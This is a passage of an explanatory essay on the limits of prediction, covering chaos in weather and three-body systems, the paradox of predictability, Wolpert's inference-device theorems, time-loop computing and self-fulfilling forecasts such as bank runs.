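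This is a scaling argument, not a proof, but errors grew at the expected rates when Valadão and colleagues simulated a simplified model of turbulence. The argument fails at the smallest scales, a fraction of a millimetre in air, where viscosity smooths out the swirls. There the exponential formula applies again, and better measurement would help in principle. But errors grow so fast at that scale that, for turbulence a kilometre across in a 10-metre-per-second wind, extending the forecast by another 100 seconds would require shrinking the starting error by a factor with more than 13,000 digits. The random motion of the air's molecules would disturb the forecast long before the error became that small. This thermal noise may also mask the effect of a real butterfly's wingbeat, because in the simulations viscosity at first shrank very small disturbances, sometimes until they were no larger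 than the noise.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long held that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. The figure comes from Jule Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Most estimates from more recent physics-based simulations are between 15 days and a little over 20.

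Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For each of 732 start times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average. In a smaller set of forecasts tuned against 32 days of weather, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and showed detectable skill until day 33.

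Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the tuning uses the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim argued that if some starting state leads GraphCast to the right weather a month later, the atmosphere is probably predictable that far ahead, at least in its large patterns. But the adjustments might also have been making up for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting conditions into a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by 21% at best.

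Their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), supports this second explanation. They left the starting conditions alone and tuned GraphCast itself to each ten-day stretch of weather. This reduced the error by 76%, compared with 79% for tuning the starting conditions. Tuning a separate correction for each day reduced it by 87%. Since tuning the model works about as well as tuning the starting conditions, the improvement can't show that the starting conditions were the problem, and some of it may come from fitting a known answer. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result reveals a longer limit on prediction in the atmosphere itself.

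AI models are also an unreliable guide to the atmosphere's limits because tiny errors in the starting conditions grow much more slowly in them than in physics-based models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models still fail to reproduce the rapid early growth. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to the training data, which are fairly coarse snapshots of the atmosphere, often 6 to 24 hours apart, that mostly leave out the small, fast motions through which errors spread. Models trained this way can also run the weather backwards with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, although a physics-based calculation run backwards breaks down almost at once.

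Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With the one-hour version, Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw tiny errors grow rapidly, much as in physics-based models, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Part of that drop may occur because the one-hour version feeds its own output back into itself 24 times a day. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) found that this kind of feedback adds error beyond the difficulty of the task. But the same trade-off between realism and accuracy appeared in a set of toy equations, where Hassanzadeh's team also varied how many of the variables the networks were given. Networks trained on complete data behaved more like the real system but forecast its large-scale behaviour about seven times worse.

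So an AI forecaster can gain accuracy by ignoring details it can't track. This helps it forecast large weather patterns but doesn't make the details predictable. None of this work has produced a month-long daily forecast that anyone could have used in advance, and two to three weeks remains the best estimate of the limit for daily forecasts.

### Black holes, atoms and chance

Planetary orbits are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them grow much more slowly than errors in weather forecasts. They increase by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every five million years, so a millionfold improvement in measurement would add nearly 70 million years to the forecast. Three bodies of similar mass can be far harder to predict. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) simulated three bodies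 that start at rest and fall towards each other. They ran 1,212 starting arrangements forward until one body escaped, then reversed all the velocities and ran each one back. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so a sufficiently accurate calculation should return to where it began.

At roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half of the triples failed to return. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy eliminated only 6 or 7% of the remaining failures. The team then applied the result to three black holes, each a million times as heavy as the Sun and about a parsec (3.3 light years, or 10⁵¹ Planck lengths) apart. To return, up to 5% of these triples would need starting positions accurate to less than one Planck length, the scale below which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to stop making sense.

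Those triples had no rotation. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, found that triples with a more typical amount of rotation last longer and amplify errors faster, and that the unpredictable share rises to about 30%. The team had assumed that triples without rotation would be the most chaotic. For smaller systems, such as three asteroids, the share reaches about 50%. The term "fundamentally unpredictable", used in both papers, is a bit stronger than the evidence allows, since nobody has a tested theory of what happens below the Planck length. In practice the forecast would usually fail sooner, because the weak pull of other bodies in the universe disturbs the triple more than a shift of one Planck length would.

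Quantum mechanics adds uncertainty that better instruments can't remove. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can know both where a particle is and how fast it is moving, and the theory gives only a probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour. Physicists disagree about whether this is real chance. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result happens in some branch, and in some other interpretations, a hidden cause fixes the result but nobody can learn it in advance. Under all these interpretations, the best forecast for a fair quantum coin toss is 50%, which gives a person and a superintelligence the same expected Brier score of 0.25.

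Most of this randomness averages out in large objects, so a lump of radioactive metal decays at a very steady rate. Chaos can stop it from averaging out. If each bounce in a pinball machine multiplies an error by five, an uncertainty the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 12 centimetres in 13 bounces, which is too large to predict where on the table the ball will be.

We don't know whether anything similar happens in people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically under some conditions but not others. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable for any intelligence, but they admit that nobody knows whether tiny differences among atoms are amplified all the way up to decisions. The evidence about neurons therefore tells us little about whether, for example, a council will vote for a flood wall.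 People often make that sort of decision for stable reasons that others know well.

### The cost of simulating everything

A machine with perfect measurements would still have to calculate the future from them. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd treats every particle as a store of information and every interaction between particles as a step of computation. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* gives the resulting totals as about 10⁹⁰ bits and at most 10¹²⁰ operations since the universe began. Lloyd's totals are also the minimum a computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. A machine inside the universe has only part of it to compute with, so it can't simulate the whole in full detail, and having to simulate itself would be a further difficulty. If an agent claims to have simulated complete timelines of our world, its simulations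 must therefore have left out most of the world.

Even small things can take a lot of computing resources to simulate in full detail. An ordinary computer generally needs 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, to describe 300 quantum particles with two states each. That is more than Lloyd's count of bits in the universe. A quantum computer could represent the particles with 300 quantum bits. But by the same reasoning, simulating a town in full detail would take at least as many quantum bits as the town contains.

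Forecasters rarely need that much detail, since a useful flood forecast doesn't have to follow each molecule in the river. For chaotic systems with few parts, measurement is a bigger obstacle than computing, because no instrument could measure the starting conditions to the 100 digits that a computer can easily handle. Each further e-folding time requires less than half a decimal digit of extra precision, and the simulations of three bodies took seven hours on average and a month at most.

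### What stays predictable

Suppose that two players play 101 points, and the stronger one wins each point with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. The most likely sequence is that the stronger player wins every point, and even that has a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻²³, so no forecaster will predict the exact course of such a match. But the stronger player has about a 98% chance of winning more points overall, which can be calculated without a simulation. A forecast of the winner is therefore much easier to believe than a forecast of the full sequence of points.

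Averages can also remain predictable in chaotic systems. When Boekholt and colleagues repeated their simulations with much higher precision, individual triples often broke up at completely different times, but the overall distribution of lifetimes was statistically indistinguishable from the original (p = 0.72). An agent with less precise arithmetic would therefore get the distribution right even though it would be wrong about most of the difficult triples.

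Slow patterns in the atmosphere can be predicted further ahead than daily details. Benincasa, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes*, write that chaos destroys forecasts of daily rainfall after one to two weeks. Beyond that, forecasters can still get some skill from slower oscillations such as the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of storms and winds that travels east through the tropics over 30 to 60 days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) similarly argues that the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere and not to its most predictable patterns. It cites the GraphCast experiments as a demonstration. Vonich and Hakim's second study weakened that support, but the evidence from slow oscillations doesn't depend on those experiments.

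Constraints also help with forecasting. Apart from migration, a country can't have more 60-year-olds in 2046 than it has 40-year-olds now. A pension planner can rely on this limit without predicting elections.

Like base rates, averages are reliable only while the process that produces them stays the same. Heninger and Johnson note that some chaotic systems can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, or drift unpredictably between them, and then even the statistics are hard to forecast. Human affairs seem to include many such systems.

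Some commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post objected that intelligence is mostly about steering events rather than predicting them. An expert pinball player, for example, keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. This is a good point about agents that act, but it doesn't apply to a pure oracle, which can only make predictions.

### How much room is left

Like the expected Brier score, the expected value of another common score, the log loss, splits into irreducible uncertainty and the forecaster's own error. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, writes its expected value as

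*H*(*Y* | *I*) + *D*(*p* ‖ *q*).

The first term, the conditional entropy, is the irreducible uncertainty about the outcome *Y* given the information *I*. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty for stating *q* when the best forecast from that information was *p*. (Strictly, it is an average over the situations in which the forecaster might be.)

Suppose that the best forecast from the available information is 70% and an overconfident forecaster says 90%. Under logarithmic scoring with base 2, the forecaster's expected penalty is 1.10, of which 0.88 is unavoidable with that information and 0.22 comes from the forecaster's own error. Saying 50% would have given a penalty of exactly 1, so this forecaster would have done better to admit complete ignorance. If the best forecast is 70% on half of such questions and 30% on the other half, even a perfect forecaster's expected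 penalty is only 0.12 lower than that of someone who always says 50%. More computing power can reduce the forecaster's own error to zero, but only better information can lower the minimum penalty.

Nobody can observe *p*, so nobody can tell from a score alone how much of it is floor. This is why forecasters disagree about how much better AI systems could become. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks there may be little room for improvement. In that study, markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings. Perhaps the simple models were already close to the floor, and their remaining error was due to chance.

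Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in August 2026 in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that these percentages look small partly because of what they measure. The simple sports model used which team was at home and how often each team had won. It did 0.8 percentage points better than a model that used only which team was at home, and the market did another 0.4 points better than the simple model. So the market's advantage was half as large as the gain from including how good the teams were. The film model already used the number of screens a film was showing on and how often people searched for it, which is enough to tell a blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

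Sport is also an odd test of the limits of prediction because leagues, unlike politics, have rules meant to keep results uncertain. These rules cap salaries and give weak teams the first pick of new players, since few people would watch a contest whose winner they already knew. On sports questions, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than always forecasting 50%. On Metaculus's questions, which are mostly about world affairs, the professional forecasters' advantage is 0.13.

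That comparison shows that the sports figures don't carry over to politics, but not that political forecasts could improve much. Many political questions are easy, as Alexander says, and a forecaster can do much better than always saying 50% just by recognising that the United States won't bomb Canada next month. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and the professionals score about 0.12. The dispute is about how much of that 0.12 better forecasters could remove.

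Alexander tries to estimate how good AI forecasting could become by using "anchors", past improvements that AI might repeat. The estimates use a rough scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If it improves on Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety says it improved on ordinary superforecasters, it would reach 65. Alexander puts the chance that AI ends up far beyond the best humans at about 70%, and the chance that it plateaus at or slightly above their level at 30%.

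These anchors show what further progress would look like, but they are weak evidence that it will happen. Each relies on a past gain being repeated at the same size, but gains should shrink as forecasters approach a floor, wherever it is. Alexander also suggests that a genius who fully understood AI and economics might face almost no irreducible uncertainty about a question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on future laws and governments.

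Still, Alexander's argument is stronger. The sports and film results don't establish a limit for other subjects, and AI systems can reduce the lowest achievable error as well as approach it, because they read far more than any person has time for. As one of Heninger and Johnson's commenters pointed out, a machine could forecast much better than any human and still be nowhere near omniscient. Even 65 on Alexander's scale is a long way from 100. Smaller gains could matter too. Askwho Casts AI, which publishes audio versions of such essays, summarises Alexander as saying that an improvement of perhaps 4 to 12 percentage points on prediction markets could have enormous practical value.

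Alexander expects the trend to become clear within a year or two. If AI systems level off near the best humans, that would fit Reeves's view without proving it, because the systems mostly rely on the same news and many of them have access to the same market prices. They would have reached the lowest error possible for forecasters who rely on the news. Someone with satellite images of the border or a contact in the ministry could get a lower error.

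## Why a predictor inside the world cannot foresee everything

Suppose a machine had the knowledge and calculating power of Laplace's intelligence and existed in a deterministic world, where the present completely fixes the future. It would still get some predictions wrong, because its predictions are events in that world and can affect what happens next.

### The two-lamp device

A box has a red lamp, a green lamp and a button of each colour. You press the button that matches the lamp you expect to light, and a minute later one of the lamps comes on. But the builder has crossed the wires, so each button lights the lamp of the other colour. The box is a counterpredictive device, which takes in a prediction of what it will do and does the opposite. The philosopher Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that such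 a device is mundane and that nothing about a deterministic world would prevent anyone from building one.

Now let the machine press a button. Philosophers call the result the paradox of predictability, and it rests on five assumptions:

1. The world is deterministic.
2. The machine knows the laws and the complete state of the world at some earlier time.
3. It can calculate the consequences before a lamp lights.
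4. It presses the button for the colour it has calculated, early enough for the device to respond.
5. The device works as built.

Suppose a machine predicts which of two coloured lamps will light by pressing the button of that colour, but each button is wired to light the other lamp. The prediction will be wrong even if the world is deterministic, however much the machine knows and however fast it computes. If *P* is the colour the machine announces and *A* is the colour that lights, a correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, but the crossed wires ensure that *A* = not-*P*. No colour can satisfy both conditions.

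So the five assumptions can't all be true. Determinism, knowledge and speed only make the failure surprising. The contradiction arises even without determinism, because no one, not even a lucky guesser, can make a correct prediction, give it to the device in time, and have the device work properly.

The contradiction disappears if the machine can keep its prediction from the device. Suppose it presses the red button, writes "green" on a piece of paper and seals it in an envelope. The green lamp lights, so the sealed prediction is correct. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, makes the same point about a machine that stores the correct answer in its memory but can't reveal it without making it false. The paradox therefore limits what a predictor can tell the device, but it doesn't show that the outcome is undetermined, or even that the machine doesn't know it.

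Giving a probability instead of a colour doesn't help. Suppose the device receives the machine's predicted probability of red, lights green if it is 50% or more, and lights red otherwise. The machine's best answer is 50%, which someone who knew nothing about the device could also give.

A faster predictor doesn't help either. Several philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s treated the paradox as a race, in which the predictor and the device keep revising their prediction and response until time runs out. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) replies that there is no race if the predictor has to announce its prediction at a set time, such as a minute before the lamp lights. The device then only has to react within a minute. A predictor that could wait until the device no longer had time to respond might get the colour right, but this would hardly count as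 predicting it.

### Predicting from inside and from outside

In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven used counterpredictive behaviour to argue for an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. In his version, a person who wants to be unpredictable doesn't need to be told the prediction. They have the same information as the predictor and can reason equally well, so they work out the prediction and do something else. Keeping a prediction secret therefore protects it only if the person can't work it out. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or none.

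Rummens and Cuypers argue that this conclusion confuses two kinds of predictability. External predictability means that an observer outside the world could work out everything that happens in it, while embedded predictability means that something inside the world could do so. Determinism implies only the external kind.

They explain the difference by counting equations. Let *U*₀ be the state of the world at the start. In a deterministic world, it fixes both the machine's announcement and the lamp's colour:

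*P* = *g*(*U*₀) and *A* = *h*(*U*₀),

where the laws of nature supply the functions *g* and *h*. An outside observer makes a separate prediction, *P*\*, which isn't an event in the world, and only has to choose *P*\* = *A*. That makes three equations for three unknowns. An embedded predictor needs *P* = *A*, but the starting state has already fixed both values. Three equations now have to agree on two unknowns, and nothing guarantees that they will. If the machine presses red whenever it can't find a consistent answer, the outside observer can see that it will press red and that the green lamp will light.

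This refutes Scriven's conclusion. The starting information does imply which lamp will light, and a box with crossed wires is as hard to predict aloud as a stubborn person. Rummens later conceded that the idea of an outside observer is poorly defined, because nobody can say what powers the observer would have, and he suggested dropping it. The argument doesn't need an outside observer, since the sealed envelope shows that a correct prediction can exist.

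Most predictions avoid the problem because they barely affect what they predict. Calculating Jupiter's orbit has a gravitational effect on Jupiter, but astronomers can safely ignore it. Other predictions help make themselves true. If a device always lights the lamp that someone predicts, every prediction given to it is correct. People fall somewhere between this device and one that always lights the other lamp, so some forecasts about people remain correct even after those people hear them and react.

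Keeping a prediction secret can be difficult if the predictor also uses it. Rummens notes that using a prediction in dealings with the person concerned may allow that person to discover it. For example, if a machine has secretly predicted that a council will reject a flood wall, and it starts moving its own equipment uphill, the move gives the council a hint about the prediction.

### Rival explanations

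Philosophers disagree about why a machine with perfect information would fail, but Ismael argues that nothing inside the world could have perfect information. In Newton's physics, a list of objects with their positions and speeds doesn't determine what happens next unless the list is complete, because a missing object could exert a force. A machine could add to its list forever without learning that it was complete. Relativity creates a similar difficulty because no influence travels faster than light. At noon, a machine on Earth can't have seen a flare that erupted on the Sun at 11:55, since the light arrives at about 12:03. Any prediction made at noon about a later time could be missing such a cause.

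This is a good reason to doubt that Laplace's intelligence could exist inside the world it predicts. But it doesn't explain well why the machine's announcement about the lamps is wrong, because a solar flare is unlikely to uncross the wires. Dorst adds in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that a machine might guess that its list was complete and happen to be right. It would then have all the information it needed, whether or not this counted as knowledge, and its announcement would still be wrong.

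In a 2022 article in Synthese, Dorst thinks the paradox favours a Humean view of the laws of nature, on which laws are patterns that summarise everything that ever happens. The rival view is that laws already exist as part of the world and produce or constrain what happens next. If laws are summaries, they also cover the machine's announcement and the device's response. Suppose the machine knows the past state, calculates correctly from what it takes to be the laws, and announces the result. The device makes the announcement false, so those can't have been the true laws. Dorst compares this to guessing a melody by playing a note that becomes part of the melody.

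Dorst also imagines two colleagues, Avi and Trey. Avi has guessed the laws and the complete state of the world at some past time. Trey plans to use this guess to calculate which lamp a counterpredictive device will light, then feed the result into the device. If Trey succeeds, Avi's guess must have been wrong, and the same would be true of any revised guess Trey used in this way. Dorst finds it very strange that Trey's plans could count against a guess about the past, unless the laws depend partly on what Trey does.

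But determinism already explains the connection. The past state that Avi is trying to guess also caused Avi's guess and Trey's plan. Some past states lead to a correct guess, and others lead to Trey feeding the result into a working device, but no past state leads to both. Learning about Trey's plan therefore gives Avi evidence about the past, much as a stomach ache is evidence about what someone ate yesterday.

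The Humean explanation also has a serious drawback, as Dorst acknowledges. It works only if future events don't exist yet, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin argue instead that a logically impossible combination needs no further explanation. Dorst agrees that we don't need one, but would prefer one if it is available.

According to Rummens, Victor Gijsbers instead traces every example of the paradox to undecidability, the kind of limit that Alan Turing found in computing. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write another that checked whether it would itself stop and then did the opposite. The two-lamp device uses the same trick, but Rummens replies that some clear examples of the paradox involve nothing undecidable. Anyone who knows which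 button the machine will press can work out which lamp will light, and so can the machine.

The engineer Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that the paradox shows nothing about determinism. In the example, a row of dominoes is about to topple, and you predict what the last one will do by putting a heavy block in one of two slots. A block in the "it will fall" slot props the domino up, while a block in the "it will stand" slot leaves it unsupported. Without the labels, your task is to make a supported domino fall or an unsupported one stand, which is impossible because the dominoes reliably obey physical laws. Syrakos hopes that people have a kind of free will that determinism rules out, but doesn't think the paradox supports it.

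Syrakos is right about determinism, but the paradox still shows that no oracle can give a true answer to every question from every listener, because some listeners will use the answer to make it false. Ismael (2025), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, calls this interference and distinguishes it from ignorance and disturbance. If an obstacle blocks your view, you are ignorant of something that is there anyway. If you let air out of a tyre while checking its pressure, you disturb what you wanted to measure. An election forecast interferes when it changes how people vote, because the result it is meant to predict then depends partly on the forecast. Better instruments can reduce ignorance and disturbance, but they can't remove interference.

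Syrakos gives a separate reason why a machine can't predict itself in full detail. Its memory would have to hold both the prediction program and a description of the memory's own future contents. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory would generally need all of them to record just one of its future states, leaving no room for the program. It could still make rough predictions about itself, as people do.

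### "Will your answer to this be no?"

Sealing a prediction in an envelope defeats the two-lamp device, but it doesn't help a predictor answer the question "Will your answer to this be no?" Answering yes is wrong because the answer isn't no, and answering no is wrong because the answer is no. This holds even if nobody ever sees the answer.

The physicist David Wolpert has turned this puzzle into a theorem about physical devices. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, showed that observing, predicting and remembering share a mathematical structure, and called anything with that structure an inference device. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version of the theory. Let *u* be a possible history of the whole world. The device consists of two functions:

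- *X*(*u*) is how someone has set the device up, including the question it has to answer.
- *Y*(*u*) is its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no.

Both depend on *u* because the device is part of the world. Now let Γ(*u*) be something you want to know, such as whether the sky will be clear or cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setting *x* such that in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*,

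*Y*(*u*) = 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ, and *Y*(*u*) = −1 otherwise.

For each kind of sky, you can set up the device so that the laws of nature guarantee a correct yes-or-no answer.

Wolpert proves that for every device there is something it can't infer. In his proof, the device answers 1 for yes and −1 for no, and it must say whether its own answer will be −1. Answering yes makes the answer 1, and answering no makes it −1, so the device is wrong either way.

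The question doesn't have to mention the device. Suppose a light in the next room will be on at noon if the device answers yes and off if it answers no. Then the device can't correctly answer "Will that light be off at noon?" To construct such a question without a light, Wolpert takes every state the world could be in if the device answers yes, follows those states forward to noon, and asks whether the world at noon will be outside the resulting set.

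The theorem assumes very little about the world. It would hold in a finite world with no chaos or quantum uncertainty, and for a device that was more powerful than any ordinary computer or could send signals faster than light. It would hold even if someone gave the device the future value it was trying to predict, because its conclusion still couldn't be guaranteed correct. Adding a second device to answer the questions the first can't answer doesn't solve the problem, because the two together count as a single device, and there is something this larger device can't infer.

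Wolpert also proved that two devices that people can set up independently can't both infer each other's answers. For example, someone could ask Bob whether Alice is answering yes, and ask Alice whether Bob is *not* answering yes. If Bob is right, their answers match, and if Alice is right, their answers differ, so they can't both be right. In any group of such devices, at most one can infer the answers of all the others. If two rival AI systems both claimed to foresee everything, including each other's answers, at least one would be mistaken.

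These theorems don't show that any question of practical interest is unpredictable. Each device must fail on some question, but a different device might answer it, and the first could still be right about every flood and election. The theorems also concern guaranteed correctness, while most people would be satisfied with a predictor that was nearly always right. Wolpert therefore says the results prove Laplace wrong only in a limited sense.

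### A machine that gets results back from the future

An agent might instead claim that its information came from the future, through a loop in time. Nobody knows whether such loops are possible, but researchers have worked out what a computer could do with one.

Suppose the loop carries a single bit, 0 or 1. The computer flips the bit it receives and sends the result back in time, where it becomes the bit the computer received. If the computer receives a 0, it sends back a 1, so it should have received a 1. This is a small version of the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller prevents their own birth.

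In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that in a time loop, what arrives in the past must match what leaves the future. Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this rule, but Deutsch also allowed probabilities. If a 1 arrives with probability *p*, the computer sends back a 1 with probability 1 − *p*. The rule requires these to be equal, so *p* = ½. In the same way, the time traveller is born with probability one half.

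In *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Watrous (2008) studied what a computer could do under this rule. A good method is to write a program for which only the right answer reproduces itself. They reject the more obvious method of running a very long calculation and sending the answer back to the start, partly because the computer would still have to do all the work.

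Suppose one of the numbers from 0 to 7 opens a lock. The program tests whichever number arrives. If that number opens the lock, the program sends it back unchanged. Otherwise, it sends back the next number, with 0 following 7. If the right number is 5, 3 can't be the number that keeps arriving, because the program would turn it into 4. Only 5 would be sent back unchanged, so 5 arrives. Even if the lock had a hundred digits, the program would need only one test, and nobody would have searched for the answer. Aaronson and Watrous compare this to someone travelling back in time and dictating Shakespeare's plays to Shakespeare, so that nobody ever composed them.

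They proved that such a computer could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. One example is whether White can force a win from a given position on an *n* × *n* Go board within *n*² moves. A quantum computer with a loop could efficiently solve exactly the same problems.

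The method for these problems breaks the long calculation into single steps. The program receives one stage of the calculation with a yes or no attached, and sends back the next stage. When it reaches the end, it attaches the result and returns to the beginning. The program leaves the probabilities unchanged only if every stage is equally likely and has the correct answer attached, so the user can read the answer from whichever stage arrives.

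Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini showed in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (2016) that a computer could even solve Turing's halting problem if the size of the time loop had no limit. But some programs don't work in an unlimited loop, such as one that adds 1 to whatever number arrives, because no set of probabilities for the number stays the same after 1 is added.

All this computing power wouldn't help anyone announce a correct prediction of the two-lamp device. Suppose a user receives a message from one minute in the future naming the lamp that will light, presses the matching button, and then sends back a report of which lamp lit. If the message is "red", the green lamp lights and the report is "green", and vice versa, so no definite message can be both true and the same as the report. Under Deutsch's rule, the message is "red" half the time and "green" half the time, which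 gives the report the same probabilities as the message, but each message still names the wrong lamp.

Seth Lloyd and colleagues proposed a different rule in 2011, which in effect keeps only the runs in which the message that leaves matches the one that arrived. Suppose the device has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The rule keeps only the runs in which it fails, so the message is true and the device always breaks. If the device can't fail, the rule gives no result. Aaronson and colleagues mention that some other consistent history might occur instead, such as one in which the computer never turns on.

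In a time loop, the user can receive a false message or no message, or the device can break, but the user cannot receive a true message and then make it false. A message about next week's earthquake avoids this problem because the user could do nothing to prevent the earthquake.

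## Predictions that change what they predict

The two-lamp device always does the opposite of what it is predicted to do. People are less stubborn. When depositors, voters or drivers hear a forecast, some of them change their plans, and the event becomes somewhat more or less likely. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster publishes, and let *f*(*p*) be the true probability of the event once people have heard *p* and reacted. The function *f* is the reaction function. A published forecast is accurate if

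*p* = *f*(*p*).

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, which here means a forecast that remains correct after everyone has reacted to it. If people's reactions don't affect the outcome, as with an eclipse, *f*(*p*) is the same number whatever the forecaster publishes, and that number is the only fixed point.

### Runs, crowds and epidemics

A bank can fail because people expect it to fail. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the reaction function is

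*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The three brackets make *f*(*p*) equal to *p* at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper publishes 10%, most depositors leave their money where it is, and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 90%, enough of them rush to withdraw their money that the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling. The bank's loans and reserves are the same in either case, so even someone who knew everything about the bank and its customers couldn't say which forecast was correct.

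A forecast of 60% is also correct, but it is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 55% instead, the true chance becomes about 54%, and if it keeps publishing the updated figure, the forecast falls to 10%. Starting from 65%, the forecast rises to 90%.

Now suppose that people like a beach only when it is quiet, and that the chance of a crowd is *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. A forecast of 80% keeps so many people away that the chance falls to 20%, and a forecast of 20% raises it to 80%. The only correct forecast is 50%.

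Sometimes no forecast is correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that orders social distancing only if the published probability of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. In this simplified example, distancing always prevents an outbreak, and one always occurs without it. A forecast of 50% or less therefore makes an outbreak certain, and a higher forecast prevents it.

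| Published forecast | True chance of a bank run | True chance of a crowded beach | True chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 30% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 50% | 48% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The outbreak column is the counterpredictive device again, with a government in place of the crossed wires.

### When a correct forecast exists

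In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in one paper and Herbert Simon in another used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecaster can influence an outcome and still be right about it (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). The proof requires the true probability to vary continuously with the forecast, without jumping when the forecast changes very slightly.

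For a single event, the gap *f*(*p*) − *p* can't be negative when *p* is 0 or positive when *p* is 1, because *f*(*p*) is a probability and must lie between 0 and 1. If *f* is continuous, the gap must therefore be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and at that point *f*(*p*) = *p*. For questions with more than two possible answers, L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

This answers Morgenstern's general claim but guarantees little. The uninformative 50% forecast for the beach is a fixed point, and so are two opposite forecasts for the bank. Perdomo adds that the 1954 papers didn't address how to find a fixed point efficiently.

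Continuity is a reasonable assumption when many people react separately. If the levels of risk at which depositors withdraw their money are well spread out, raising the forecast by one point affects only a few of them. Continuity is a poor assumption when an institution acts at a threshold. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed line.

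Perdomo shows that a forecaster can cope with jumps by randomising. Suppose the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. No single number is correct, but a forecaster who publishes 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half is right on average. Perdomo also gives an efficient method for doing this over many cases without knowing the reaction function. In each round, the forecaster looks for a forecast at which the errors from similar past cases cancel out. Each round produces a prediction rule, and after the last round the forecaster picks one of these rules at random for every new case. After *n* rounds, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*.

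In the Covid example, this looks more like a trick. Half the time, the forecaster would publish 50% and an outbreak would follow. The other half, the forecaster would publish 50.1% and there would be no outbreak. The forecasts are calibrated as long as nobody distinguishes between the two numbers, but anyone who noticed which one was published would know whether an outbreak would follow.

Boeken and colleagues offer a better remedy, in which the forecaster gives the government a probability of an outbreak for each action it might take: 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Both figures remain correct whatever the government decides after reading them. The council deciding on its flood wall needed the same kind of forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change likewise publishes temperature forecasts for several air pollution scenarios.

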